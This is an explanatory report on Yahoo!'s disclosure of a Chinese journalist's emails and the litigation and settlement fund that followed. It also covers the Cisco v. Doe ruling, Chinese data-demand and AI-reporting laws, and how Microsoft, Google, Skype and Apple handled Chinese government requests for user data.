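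Callahan still stood by his main point. China's secrecy law covers military, economic and scientific information, so the words "state secrets" did not show that the case was political. Lantos replied that any reasonable person in China would have known what the phrase meant. David Wu, a congressman from Oregon, made a better argument, based on who sent the order. It came from the State Security Bureau, which he compared to the KGB, whereas an ordinary criminal inquiry would come from the Public Security Bureau. He thought a demand from State Security should have alarmed people throughout the company. The order still did not prove that the target was a dissident, but it gave Yahoo!'s lawyers good reason to find out more, and it made Callahan's claim of "no information" indefensible.

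The personal consequences were slight. Callahan confirmed that Yahoo! had fired nobody over the false testimony, and he became an executive vice president that year. Yahoo!'s share price fell 5% on the day of the hearing, according to a 2012 internal email quoted in *Inside the decades-long fight over Yahoo's misdeeds in China* (Guo, 2023). That same day, congressman Chris Smith cited press reports that shares in an Alibaba company had roughly tripled on their debut in Hong Kong. Yahoo! owned about 40% of Alibaba, so it may not have lost money overall that day.

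Several members asked what would happen if the same order arrived tomorrow. Callahan answered that the company that now controlled Yahoo! China would decide. Smith asked how many other users Yahoo! had helped to put in prison. Callahan said that Chinese law might treat the records as state secrets and that Yahoo! no longer controlled them, but he agreed to have outside lawyers look into it.

Yang was more forthcoming about countries that Yahoo! had yet to enter. He said that for markets such as Vietnam, the company was looking for ways to keep data out of reach of local police, through either its legal structure or limits on who could access accounts. He added that a team of senior staff now assessed the human rights risks of new products and markets. Yahoo! later ran its Vietnamese-language service from Singapore, which is the clearest case of later users outside China benefiting from what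 happened to Shi.

### The lawsuit that no court decided

Wang Xiaoning and his wife, Yu Ling, sued Yahoo! and its Hong Kong subsidiary in a federal court in California in April 2007, and Shi soon joined them. They alleged that Yahoo! had aided and abetted the men's arrest, imprisonment and torture by giving their email records to the Chinese authorities. They also sued Alibaba but dropped it from the case in July.

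Yahoo! denied responsibility and said it had merely complied with Chinese law, The New York Sun's *Yahoo Settles Lawsuit With Journalists' Families* reported. It also argued that an American court should not hear the case. Its grounds included the act of state doctrine, under which American courts do not judge the validity of a foreign government's official acts on its own territory, and the argument that relations with China were a matter for the president and Congress. The Hong Kong company said the California court had no jurisdiction over it.

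These arguments had some merit, because it is hard to hold a company liable for assisting an unlawful arrest without first deciding that the arrest was unlawful. But the court never ruled on them. On 31 October 2007 it allowed the plaintiffs to gather evidence only on the Hong Kong company's links with California. The congressional hearing took place six days later.

Smith told the Yahoo! executives to reach a generous settlement. Lantos, who was harsher, had asked Callahan in 2006 what the company had done for Shi's family, and he now learned that it still had not contacted them. Shi's mother, Gao Qinsheng, and Yu Ling were sitting behind the witnesses. Yang met them right after the hearing, and three days later the two sides had an outline agreement. The families' lawyer told the Los Angeles Times (*Yahoo to pay Chinese families*) that serious talks had begun only that week.

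Yahoo! paid $3.2 million to each family and $17.3 million to set up a fund for other dissidents, according to *Depu et al v. Oath Holdings, Inc. et al* (2022), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in a later dispute over the money. In return, the plaintiffs dropped the suit permanently. No judge ruled on whether Yahoo! was liable or whether a foreign order would have excused it.

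Yahoo! prepared a script for staff who might be asked whether Congress had forced it to settle. They were to reply that this was "not a legal calculation but a humanitarian decision". That is hard to accept, because Yahoo! had made no serious offer in seven months of litigation and then settled within a week of a morning of public shaming in Congress.

Such publicity depends on somebody finding out about a disclosure. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, observed that uncovering the cases of Shi and Wang had taken a great deal of detective work, and that nobody knew how many other dissidents had suffered in the same way.

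### Where the fund's money went

Yahoo! gave the $17.3 million to the Laogai Research Foundation, a Washington group that documented China's prison labour system. Its director, Harry Wu, had spent almost two decades in Chinese labour camps and had accompanied the families to the hearing.

The settlement allowed the foundation to use the money in three ways. It could help people, mainly Chinese, imprisoned for expressing their views. It could spend up to $1 million a year on its own running costs and educational work. And it could pay off claims against Yahoo!, provided the claimant signed a release that Yahoo! had approved. Yahoo!'s announcement described only the first of these. The fund was therefore also a way to protect the company from lawsuits, and this purpose soon conflicted with helping victims. According to Guo, board members discussed helping two more imprisoned Yahoo! users at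 a meeting in April 2009, and Yahoo!'s representative made it clear that the users would have to agree not to sue. That year Yahoo! also had $3.5 million set aside in a separate trust for future lawsuits. The public did not hear of this trust until dissidents went to court years later.

In January 2008, Harry Wu spent $1.5 million of the fund on a house in Washington for the foundation's office and a museum. Dissidents who later sued alleged that less than $650,000, about 4% of the fund, had gone to people like them, while $14 million had benefited Wu and his foundation. Some of the defendants dispute these figures. Yu Ling sued Wu separately, and Courthouse News' *Chinese Couple Say They Were Extorted After Settling With Yahoo!* reported her claim that he had extorted millions of dollars from her and her husband.

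Yahoo! had a seat on the fund's board and could see much of this. In 2013 another board member wrote to Yahoo!'s representative that they needed "an intervention", and the representative agreed. Yet when shareholders asked about the fund, executives replied that Yahoo! had no ownership interest in it, but still cited it as proof of the company's commitment to human rights. Yahoo! quietly ended its involvement in 2015.

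Two years later, six former prisoners sued Yahoo!, the foundation and Harry Wu's estate. The lead plaintiff, He Depu, had served eight years for inciting subversion. His wife had applied to the fund for $30,000 and received a third of that, with no explanation. A judge dismissed the case in 2018, but the D.C. Circuit revived it in *He Depu v. Yahoo! Inc* (2020). In May 2022 the district court held that the 2007 settlement had created a charitable trust, so whoever controlled the money had a legal duty to spend it on the trust's charitable purpose.

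This suit also ended in a settlement. In its *Freedom of Expression Fund Announcement* (2025), Humanitarian China reported that it would receive the roughly $3.3 million left after fees to help people imprisoned in China for what they had said or written. That is less than a fifth of the original fund, and it came twelve years after Shi left prison.

### What *Cisco v. Doe* leaves of such claims

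A user in Shi's position would now have much less bargaining power. Members of Falun Gong, a religious movement that China has banned, had sued the American network company Cisco under two statutes that Wang and Shi had also used, alleging that it built surveillance technology which the Chinese authorities used to find and arrest them. On 23 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against them in *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026).

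| Claim against Yahoo! in 2007 | What the law covers | Effect of *Cisco v. Doe* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alien Tort Statute (1789) | Suits by foreigners in federal courts over breaches of international law | Courts may not create new grounds for suing |
| Torture Victim Protection Act (1991) | Damages from a person who "subjects" someone to torture | No liability for aiding and abetting |
| Electronic Communications Privacy Act (1986) | Disclosure of users' communications by service providers | None |
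| California law | Assault, battery, false imprisonment, infliction of emotional distress | None |

The Alien Tort Statute lets federal courts hear certain cases but does not specify what a foreigner may sue for. In *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004), the Supreme Court suggested that judges might occasionally recognise a new kind of claim. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for six of the nine justices in *Cisco*, ended that possibility. She reasoned that creating a right to sue is a job for Congress, and that such cases inevitably interfere with foreign policy. The Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Closes the Door on the Alien Tort Statute* (2026) concluded that the decision effectively overrules *Sosa*. Barrett left alone only three kinds of claim known in the eighteenth century (piracy, offences against ambassadors and violations of safe conduct), none of which would help an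 email user.

On the torture statute, a larger majority held that to "subject" someone to torture means to cause it, and that a company assisting from a distance does not cause it. Ordering torture might still count under this reading, but handing over login records would not.

The 2007 case would have been difficult even before this ruling. In 2013 the Supreme Court barred claims under the Alien Tort Statute over violations committed outside the United States, and Yahoo!'s staff had disclosed the data in Beijing. The privacy and California claims survive *Cisco*, but a plaintiff would still have to persuade a judge that those laws apply to a disclosure made in China.

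Barrett noted in a footnote to her opinion that few plaintiffs had ever won a final judgment under the Alien Tort Statute, but many more had obtained large settlements. Her description comes closest to what happened in the Yahoo! case. Uncertainty about the outcome helped plaintiffs obtain these settlements, and *Cisco* removes most of it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Supreme Court's Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech* objected that the decision prevents any effective examination under federal law of whether Cisco assisted in repression. Barrett wrote that the political branches might provide redress instead.

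### A law or a code of conduct

Congress had considered doing so in 2007. Two weeks before Yang and Callahan testified, the same committee unanimously approved the Global Online Freedom Act, which Smith had written with Shi's case in mind. The bill would have prohibited American companies from giving information identifying users to officials of countries such as China, unless the US Department of Justice found a legitimate law enforcement purpose. Companies would also have had to report what content they blocked there, and people harmed by a disclosure could have sued.

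Lantos thought companies should welcome the bill, since they could tell Chinese officials that American law forbade them to comply. Yahoo!'s lawyers in Beijing had no legal ground for refusing in 2004, and the bill would have given them one, at least under American law. But it would not have protected them from arrest, and as long as staff in Beijing could open the accounts, they would have had to choose which country's law to break. A law on American companies also might not have bound Alibaba, which held the data by the time of the bill.

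Yang told Lantos that he supported the bill's goals but did not know how a company would put the bill into practice. Callahan said Yahoo! had not lobbied on it directly, though its trade associations might have. The full House never voted on the bill, and Smith's later versions also failed. The bill's conflict with local law was a serious problem, and the companies were already offering Congress an easier alternative.

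That alternative was a voluntary code, which Yahoo! had been discussing for a year and a half with other technology companies, human rights groups, academics and investors. Smith told the hearing that the code would be "cold comfort" to Shi's mother. The talks produced the Global Network Initiative, which began work in October 2008 with Google, Microsoft and Yahoo! as its first corporate members.

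Under the Initiative's principles, a company that faces a government demand should insist on proper legal procedure, get the demand in writing and interpret it narrowly. If the demand conflicts with international human rights standards, the company should seek changes to it or challenge it in court where it can. The company should also consider the risks before deciding where to collect and store data.

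These rules would have made only a limited difference in April 2004, because Yahoo! China asked for a written order and its lawyers checked the data against the wording. With a narrower reading of the order, Yahoo! China might have withheld some of the emails. The rule on where to store data would have mattered more if it had existed when Yahoo! chose to host email in China.

Independent assessors review each member every two or three years by examining how it handled a sample of real cases. The Initiative's board, which includes company representatives, then decides whether the member is making good-faith efforts to improve. Reporters Without Borders took part in the early talks but refused to endorse the result, because members could still obey repressive local laws. The Electronic Frontier Foundation left in 2013, after leaks about American surveillance showed that secrecy orders prevented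 members from speaking openly even to their partners in the Initiative. Secrecy had also hindered Woo in Hong Kong, and it prevents assessors from judging how a company responded to an order it may not disclose.

Google, Microsoft and Meta (which joined the Initiative in 2013 as Facebook) now develop AI models. All three joined as providers of services such as email, search and social networking, and the Initiative did not take up AI data until 2026.

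### Leaving China

Yahoo! left China in stages. In 2005 it gave its Chinese business to Alibaba in exchange for a stake of about 40%, and Yang took one of the four seats on Alibaba's board. He told Congress that the aim was to use local management, so the sale was a business decision rather than a response to the scandal. If anything, it made matters worse for users, because the servers stayed in China and the head office in California could no longer overrule the staff in Beijing. Lantos said that Yahoo! China would still hand over a dissident's emails if the police asked for them, and neither witness claimed otherwise.

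Alibaba closed the Yahoo! China email service in August 2013, the month Shi left prison, and invited users to move their accounts to Alibaba's own email. Yahoo! shut its Beijing research office in 2015. It withdrew its remaining services from mainland China on 1 November 2021, citing an increasingly difficult business and legal environment.

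## What can Chinese law now require of a company that holds user data?

Most of the laws a Chinese officer could cite today to demand user data did not exist when Yahoo! China received the order for Shi's account. Since 2014 the legislature has passed or rewritten statutes on espionage, cybersecurity, intelligence, data, personal information and state secrets, and since 2023 regulators have added rules for chatbots and other generative AI. These laws apply to mainland China, while Hong Kong has separate national security rules.

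### Demands for data

Article 35 of the Data Security Law, which took effect in September 2021, gives the state its most direct power to demand user data. As translated in DigiChina's *Data Security Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2021), it allows the police and state security agencies to obtain data they need to protect national security or investigate a crime, and requires organisations and individuals to cooperate. The officers must first complete "strict approval procedures", which the law leaves to other state rules. It does not mention a judge. If a company refuses, regulators can fine it 50,000 to 500,000 yuan and the managers and staff responsible 10,000 to 100,000 yuan.

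The Cybersecurity Law contains a similar duty. Article 30 requires "network operators" to give the police and state security agencies "technical support and assistance" in protecting national security and investigating crime, according to *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), an English translation from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Network operators include anyone who provides a network service, so the duty would apply to an email company or a chatbot provider. The law doesn't define technical support. Exporting an account's files would presumably count, but an officer could also read the phrase to include decrypting data or building a search tool.

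Article 70 sets the penalty for refusing. CSET's translation omits this article, but it appears in JETRO's *国家安全保障に係る主要な法制度* (2026), a Japanese trade agency's collection of Chinese security laws. Regulators first order the company to comply. If it still refuses, or the case is serious, they can impose the same fines as under the Data Security Law. The maximum for a company is about $74,000 at the exchange rate in CSET's translation. The latest amendments, which took effect on 1 January 2026, increased fines and extended the law's reach abroad, according to Library of Congress' *China* (2026), but they did not increase the fine for refusing to help the police.

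The State Security Law that ruled out refusal in 2004 is no longer in force, but the 2014 Counter-Espionage Law and its 2023 revision kept the rule. The 2014 law, as China Justice Observer (2020) summarises it, required people to give state security officers honest evidence about espionage, and they "may not refuse". The 2023 revision also broadened the offence of espionage. The English text in China Daily's *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) covers the theft or illegal supply of state secrets, intelligence or "any other document, data, material or article" related to national security. So if a journalist sent an unclassified internal notice to a foreign organisation, state security officers might now be able to treat it as espionage.

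The State Secrets Law, which did much to obstruct Woo's investigation in Hong Kong, also has a new version, in force since 1 May 2024. According to WilmerHale's *China Revised the State Secrets Law* (2024), it keeps the original definition of a state secret. The law now also has a lower category of "work secrets", which Swedish National China Centre's *Kinas underrättelselag* (2025) describes as information that is not a state secret but could cause harm if leaked. The centre thinks this makes the law less clear.

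The National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) is the best known and vaguest of these statutes. Article 7 obliges organisations and citizens to assist national intelligence work and keep its secrets. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies seek that assistance. According to the Canadian Security Intelligence Service's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions*, Article 16 allows the agencies' officers to read or collect relevant files.

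| Law | Who can demand | What | Formal instrument | Penalty for refusing | Can the company tell the user? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data Security Law, Art. 35 | Police, state security | Data for security or criminal cases | Not specified; "strict approval" first | Up to 500,000 yuan; staff up to 100,000 | Not addressed |
| Cybersecurity Law, Art. 30 | Police, state security | Technical support | Not specified | Same | Not addressed |
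| Counter-Espionage Law | State security | Evidence about espionage; files and data | Approval within the agency | Data Security Law fines; short detention for some refusals | No, if it would reveal secrets of the investigation |
| State Secrets Law | Secrecy officials, police, state security | Cooperation in leak inquiries | Not specified | Left to other laws | No, if the demand is itself secret |
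| National Intelligence Law, Arts. 7 and 14 | Intelligence agencies | "Necessary" support | Not specified | For obstruction, a warning or up to 15 days' detention | No, if it would reveal secrets of intelligence work |

In an ordinary criminal case, the police can still demand user data under the Criminal Procedure Law with an evidence-collection notice that they issue themselves, as the Beijing State Security Bureau did in 2004. Besides the penalties in the table, the Criminal Law has since 2015 provided for up to three years in prison when a network provider ignores a regulator's order to meet its security duties and this has serious consequences, such as the loss of evidence in a criminal case.

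Whether a company can warn its user depends partly on how cautious its lawyers are. The Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, generally requires companies to tell people how their data is used, except where another law requires secrecy. In principle, a company could therefore tell a user about a routine fraud inquiry. But nothing in the newer laws would make lawyers less careful about state secrets than Yahoo!'s were during Woo's inquiry.

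### Names, logs and servers

Chinese law also determines much of the user data a company will have on file when the government demands it. Article 26 of the Cybersecurity Law requires companies to obtain users' real identities before providing internet access, phone lines, instant messaging or a service for publishing information. If users won't give their real names, the company must refuse them service. A company that breaks this rule risks a fine of up to 500,000 yuan and the loss of its licence.

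Article 26 does not mention chatbots. However, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, lists identity checks among the duties that some AI providers already had under a 2023 regulation on synthetic content. It treats these duties as continuing alongside the newest rules.

Under Article 23, companies must keep "relevant network logs" for at least six months. These logs record how the network is running and any security incidents, so they would normally include login times and IP addresses. The article does not require companies to keep what their users wrote. A rule from 2000 set the retention period for internet records at 60 days. The bureau may have had that period in mind when it ordered emails from Shi's account starting on 22 February, exactly 60 days before the date of the order.

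Chinese law requires only some companies to store user data in mainland China. Article 39 of the Cybersecurity Law requires operators of "critical information infrastructure" to store personal information and important data there, and to get a security assessment before sending any of it abroad. The term covers systems in fields such as finance, energy and telecommunications whose failure could seriously harm national security or the public. The Personal Information Protection Law extends the storage rule to companies that handle more than a set amount of personal information. A small foreign service can therefore lawfully keep its Chinese users' data elsewhere, but a popular chatbot operating in China probably can't.

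### Reporting users without a demand

Under all the powers described so far, a company has to hand over data only when an officer requests it. In Shi's case, the order named the account, so nobody at Yahoo! China had to choose a suspect.

If a company must report users without being asked, it has to use its own staff or software to detect possible offences and judge whether they are offences. It may then report someone the authorities had not suspected. Yahoo! said it checked orders for a seal and interpreted them narrowly, but these safeguards would be useless without an order.

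The telecommunications rules in force in 2004 already required operators to stop forbidden content and report it. Article 49 of the Cybersecurity Law now requires network operators to delete such content, preserve the records and report it to regulators. But Article 49 mainly covers what users publish, so it does not fit a private question to a chatbot well.

China's rules for generative AI, in force since 15 August 2023, apply to services that generate text, images or other content for the public in mainland China. Under Article 14 in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, adjust the model and report to the authorities. If the provider discovers that a user is using the service for illegal activities, it must warn the user, limit what they can do, or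 suspend or end the user's access. It must also "store the relevant records and report to the relevant departments in charge".

Several things about this duty are unclear:

- **What counts as illegal.** The article refers to illegal activities, not just crimes, and does not set a minimum level of seriousness. Article 4 bans content that incites subversion or harms "the nation's image". Wang Xiaoning went to prison for journals calling for a multiparty system, so a provider could reasonably fear that a request to draft such an essay had to be reported.
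- **Who receives the report.** The police are among the departments that oversee generative AI, but so are the internet, education and broadcasting regulators. A report to one of these need not go straight to the police, though the measures do not stop a regulator from passing it on.
- **Whether the provider must look.** The duty begins when a provider discovers illegal use, and Article 14 does not order it to read every conversation. But Article 9 makes providers legally responsible as producers of the content, which gives them a strong reason to screen conversations automatically.
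- **Whether the user finds out.** A warning or suspension might alert the user, but the measures don't require the provider to disclose that it has made a report.

Article 11 of the same measures forbids providers to "illegally retain" inputs and usage records that could identify someone, or to "illegally provide" them to others. This protects users against a provider that sells their conversations, but not against the authorities, because retention and disclosure under Article 14 are legal.

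The penalties also encourage over-reporting. Regulators punish breaches of the AI measures under other laws, including the Cybersecurity Law. Under that law, a company that fails to remove, record or report forbidden content can be fined 2 million yuan in a serious case and 10 million in an exceptionally serious one, and can lose its licence. If regulators treated a provider's failure to report a user as this kind of breach, the maximum fine would be 20 times the maximum for refusing to help the police. The measures set no specific penalty for reporting a user who had done nothing wrong.

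Newer rules cover chatbots that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction, such as AI companions. The Ministry of Public Security and four other government bodies issued them in April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. They exclude customer service, work assistants, education and services that just answer questions. The rules give users some protections, according to City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a law firm's Japanese translation of the full text. Providers must encrypt conversations, control who can access them, and let users copy and delete their chat history. They can't give conversations to third parties unless the user clearly agrees or a law provides otherwise.

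That last exception leaves every power in the table intact. Providers must also keep network logs and cooperate with official inspections. Some of the safety rules will produce more sensitive records. Users must provide their age and the name of a guardian or emergency contact, and the provider must watch for extreme distress, signs of dependence and threats of self-harm. If a user's life appears to be at risk, the provider must intervene and alert the contact. These precautions may be sensible for a companion app, but the company will hold a running assessment of a user's mental state, which an officer could demand.

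The companion rules do not repeat the 2023 duty to report users engaged in illegal activities, but Latham & Watkins explains that they supplement the earlier measures, so the duty still applies. Fines under the companion rules themselves are small, at most 200,000 yuan even when someone has been harmed.

A draft Cybercrime Prevention and Control Law, published for comment in January 2026 and reproduced in NPC Observer's *网络犯罪防治法（征求意见稿）* (2026), may add to these duties. It would put the Ministry of Public Security in charge of preventing online crime and require internet, telecommunications and financial companies to help. It would also make foreign organisations that serve users in China liable if they broke its rules and harmed Chinese interests.

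### Giving data to foreign authorities

A company that holds data in mainland China now needs official permission to give it to a foreign court or police force. Article 36 of the Data Security Law applies this rule to all data, and Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law repeats it for personal information. The Chinese authorities handle foreign requests under treaties or reciprocity, so mutual legal assistance is the only safe route.

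A company that breaks Article 36, for example by answering an American search warrant without approval, faces a fine of up to 1 million yuan, or up to 5 million and the possible loss of its licence if the consequences are serious. The maximum fine under the same law for refusing a demand from the Chinese police is 500,000 yuan, a tenth as much.

Article 36 would make a case like Shi's harder to reconstruct. Woo's experts could argue about whether the material he wanted was secret, but Article 36 applies either way. If victims sued in California today and the court ordered a company to produce account records from a server in Beijing, the company would need the Chinese government's permission to reveal what it had given the authorities there.

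### Is the National Intelligence Law an unlimited duty?

Many warnings about Chinese companies rest on Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law. Three weeks after the law was enacted, *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* (Tanner, 2017) described its obligations as "ill-defined and open-ended". The American government's counter-intelligence centre (NCSC, 2023) warned that Chinese laws could compel Chinese citizens working for American firms in China to assist intelligence work.

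The law's wording partly supports this view. It does not list the kinds of assistance it covers, and the Canadian Security Intelligence Service points out that, unlike Western intelligence laws, the law does not name the agencies involved. So a company could struggle to show that a particular request fell outside the law.

Gu Bin, an academic in Beijing, defended the law in the *Financial Times*. The Diplomat's *The Real Danger of China's National Intelligence Law* (2019) replied that there was "a bloody history" behind the idea that ordinary citizens should defend the country against unspecified threats. That history is a good reason to distrust the law, but it does not establish what Article 7 requires.

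Jeremy Daum, who edits the translation site China Law Translate, has argued that the text is narrower than its critics suggest. People must assist "in accordance with law", the support must be "necessary", and another article requires intelligence work to respect human rights and lawful interests. The penalty is for obstructing intelligence officers, and the law does not state that a refusal is obstruction. (The experts whom Woo consulted disagreed on much the same point about an older offence.)

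The main verb in Article 14 is open to dispute because the Chinese word, *yaoqiu*, can mean either "request" or "require". China Justice Observer (2020) uses "may require", while in the Canadian service's account, agencies request support.

Later legislation gives the narrower reading some support. If Article 7 already obliged every company to hand over any data on request, the legislature would have had little need to write Article 35 of the Data Security Law, with its own approval procedure and fines, four years later. This evidence is only suggestive, because Chinese statutes often overlap.

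In a 2019 debate about the telecommunications company Huawei, Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, argued that what the statutes permit matters less than whether any institution could hold the Chinese state to them. Even a company with the better reading of Article 7 would need a court that would rule against a security agency.

The Yahoo! case supports Clarke's view. Yahoo! China complied 13 years before the National Intelligence Law, and the company knew of no way to appeal. The modest fines also support this view. A large company could easily afford 500,000 yuan, so one that obeys is more likely to be afraid for its licence and its staff.

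This evidence could miss successful resistance, which is hard to detect because a company that quietly persuaded an agency to narrow or withdraw a demand probably couldn't say so. But users can't rely on informal bargaining that nobody is allowed to describe.

The dispute about Article 7 makes little practical difference for conversations stored on a server in China, because the police and state security agencies have clearer powers under the other laws. It matters more when the agencies want help that those laws do not plainly cover, such as secretly monitoring a user for intelligence purposes or having an employee in China retrieve data from another country.

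### A company in 2004 and a company today

If the Beijing State Security Bureau sent its order for Shi's account today, the company's lawyers would have fewer grounds to contest it. In 2004 the bureau cited a general duty to give evidence. Chinese law now also imposes an explicit duty to hand over data, with a fixed fine for refusing. The Data Security Law added an approval procedure that could in principle restrain officers, but the law gives the company no right to see or contest the approval.

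The data would also be more useful to the police. A provider that followed the real-name rules would have Shi's real name on file, and it would have at least six months of network logs.

If Shi had pasted his notes into a Chinese chatbot and asked it to prepare them for publication abroad, the provider might have had to report him before the bureau knew anything had leaked.

Yahoo!'s best option before 2004 was to keep its users' emails on servers outside China. Many large services that operate on the mainland no longer have that option. A foreign company can still choose not to operate there, and Chinese regulators can respond by blocking it.

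## What have other foreign platforms done under Chinese demands?

Google and Microsoft built internet services in China after Yahoo! did, but neither hosted its email there. Other foreign companies let a Chinese partner run their service, moved their users' files to a Chinese host, or employed people in China who could access accounts held elsewhere. The government's leverage, which could come from a licence or subsidiary, staff, servers or decryption keys, therefore varied by company, as did the amount of user data it obtained.

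### Companies that kept email out of China

Microsoft had substantial interests in China that the government could threaten. It had operated there since 1992 and had a large research business. In May 2005 it launched a Chinese web portal with an investment fund backed by the Shanghai city government and led by a son of former president Jiang Zemin. But it kept its Chinese users' Hotmail accounts on servers abroad. Industry insiders told MacKinnon that Microsoft had refused Chinese government requests for Hotmail data because the data was outside China's legal jurisdiction.

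This evidence is weak because the insiders are unnamed and MacKinnon doesn't give the number of requests, their dates or the agency behind them. If the account is right, though, a company with many employees in China refused the government and kept its business. Keeping the servers abroad did sometimes make it hard for Chinese users to open their email.

Microsoft was more compliant on censorship. Around the start of 2006, it deleted the blog of Zhao Jing, the writer who called Yahoo! "unforgivable". After an outcry, it changed its policy so that staff would act only on a written, legally binding order, and would hide a blog from readers in China rather than delete it.

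Google opened a research centre in Beijing in July 2005 and launched a censored Chinese search engine the following January. Elliot Schrage, a Google executive, told Congress in February 2006 that the company would bring Gmail and its blogging service to China only when it was comfortable that it could protect users' privacy there. Google never brought either service to China.

On 12 January 2010 Google announced that attackers in China had broken into its systems, and that one of their main aims had been to read the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists. Google said the attackers got into two accounts and saw only details such as the creation date and subject lines. In March, Google stopped censoring its Chinese search results and redirected visitors to its Hong Kong site. The authorities later blocked most of its services on the mainland, including Gmail.

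No public case shows Google giving Gmail data to the mainland police. Google may have refused, or the police may have seen little point in asking a Beijing office for emails it couldn't retrieve. The break-in suggests that storing data abroad changes how someone in China has to get it. The hackers got far less from those two accounts than the Beijing State Security Bureau got from Yahoo! with a one-page notice.

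Facebook also has a clean record on the mainland, but that is because China has blocked the site since 2009. The company spent years trying to get back in. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, told a Senate subcommittee in April 2025 that Facebook had been willing to give the Chinese government access to user data in return. Its parent company, Meta, called her testimony false. Facebook never relaunched in China, so it is unknown how it would have responded to a demand for user data.

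### Skype's Chinese partner

Skype, the internet calling service, entered China through a joint venture with the Chinese company TOM Online, which distributed its own version of the program. In 2006, Skype acknowledged that this version filtered out certain words in text chats. Skype told users that their conversations were otherwise secure.

In October 2008, Nart Villeneuve of the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, published *Breaching Trust*, which showed that TOM-Skype was also keeping messages. Villeneuve noticed that the program sent an encrypted file to a server in China whenever he typed certain words. The servers were badly configured, so anyone could open their directories, which also held the decryption key. He found more than 166,000 logged messages from about 44,000 users. Many mentioned Falun Gong, Taiwanese independence or opposition to the Communist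 Party. Others contained nothing sensitive, and he suspected the system was also singling out particular people.

Skype's president said the company had known about the filter but not about the stored messages. The logs included messages from people outside China who had used the ordinary version of Skype to talk to someone using the Chinese version. These people had no contract with TOM Online and had probably never heard of it.

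Villeneuve could not establish whether the police had read any of this or whether an official had ordered the logging. TOM Online said only that it followed Chinese law. The servers, the key and the company that ran them were all in China, so the authorities did not need to ask Skype for anything.

### Apple's transfer of iCloud

Apple is the most useful case because it stored its Chinese customers' files abroad for years, then moved them into China, and published figures throughout. On 28 February 2018 it handed its online storage service, iCloud, to Guizhou-Cloud Big Data (GCBD) for customers with mainland accounts. According to Caixin Global's *Apple Hands Off China iCloud Data Operations* (2018), GCBD is a state-owned data management company, and the files included photos, videos, documents and device backups. Apple said it had argued unsuccessfully against applying China's new cloud-computing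 rules to iCloud (MacRumors, 2018). That July, GCBD moved the data to servers belonging to the state telephone company China Telecom (MacRumors, 2018).

Customers could close their accounts or, if they were entitled to, choose another country. They have the same choice under the current contract, Apple's *iCloud operated by GCBD Terms and Conditions*. If a customer changes region, the files move to Apple and GCBD deletes its copy, though "restrictions may apply". Yahoo! China's users never got such a clear warning of who held their data.

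Apple also moved the decryption keys to China. It had wanted to keep them in the United States, but Chinese officials wanted them in China, according to MacRumors' *Apple's Security Compromises in China Outlined in New Report* (2021), which summarises a *New York Times* investigation based on internal documents and interviews with 17 current and former Apple employees. The *Times* reporters wrote that state employees physically managed the computers and that the keys were stored in the same data centres as the files they protected, in a passage quoted in Tsai's *A Hard Bargain for Apple in China* (2021). China had also refused to certify the tamper-resistant devices, made by the French company Thales, that Apple wanted to use to store the keys, so Apple built its own, The Hacker News (2021) reported.

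Apple replied that it had never compromised the security of its users or their data in China. The *Times* found no evidence that the government had used the keys to get into accounts. But security experts and Apple engineers told the newspaper that the arrangement would make it nearly impossible to stop the authorities if they tried.

The Chinese authorities had an easier way to get the data. American law generally bars American companies from giving the content of customers' files directly to foreign police. Cuaxospa's *Apple forjó su imperio con China, pero ha tenido que hacer concesiones* (2021), a Spanish-language summary of the investigation, reports that Apple got around this by making GCBD the legal owner of the data, and that the Chinese authorities now ask GCBD for it. The contract was changed to match, and ElcomSoft's *Legal and Technical Implications of Chinese iCloud Operations*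 quotes a clause in which the customer agrees that Apple and GCBD "will have access to all data" stored on the service.

Apple had more to lose in China than Yahoo! did. It assembled nearly all its products and made about a fifth of its sales there, so the government could have hurt it badly without interfering with its servers.

### What Apple has disclosed since

Every six months, Apple publishes a transparency report that counts government requests and its responses to them. The table shows requests from mainland China about Apple accounts. The row for the last full half-year before the transfer comes from Apple's *Report on Government and Private Party Requests for Customer Information*, and the other rows come from its later reports.

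| Half-year | Requests | Accounts named | Challenged or rejected | Non-content data only | Content disclosed | Share answered with data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jul–Dec 2017 | 35 | 585 | 1 | 31 | 0 | 89% |
| Jul–Dec 2020 | 35 | 90 | 1 | 24 | 3 | 77% |
| Jan–Jun 2023 | 104 | 636 | 11 | 60 | 8 | 65% |
| Jul–Dec 2024 | 468 | 2,711 | 6 | 214 | 103 | 68% |
| Jul–Dec 2025 | 441 | 2,461 | 3 | 95 | 293 | 88% |

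Apple answered about the same share of Chinese police requests in late 2025 as in late 2017, but the kind of data it disclosed changed. In late 2017 it gave the police names, addresses and similar records, and no content. In late 2025 it disclosed content in response to two-thirds of their requests. Content can include stored photos, emails, backups, contacts or calendars. Governments in the rest of the Asia-Pacific region made 1,647 account requests in the same six months and got content eight times.

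The transfer probably made these disclosures possible, but it probably does not account for the later increase. Nearly three years after the transfer, Apple reported only three content disclosures in six months, and the steep rise came after the first half of 2023. Apple's reports do not explain the rise. The police may have learned what they could ask for, or Apple may have begun counting requests that it had previously left to GCBD.

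The counts could also be too low. Apple describes them as requests that it received, so a demand sent only to GCBD might not appear. Apple says its contracts require service providers to apply the same standard when responding to government requests, but that requirement doesn't show how often GCBD receives them.

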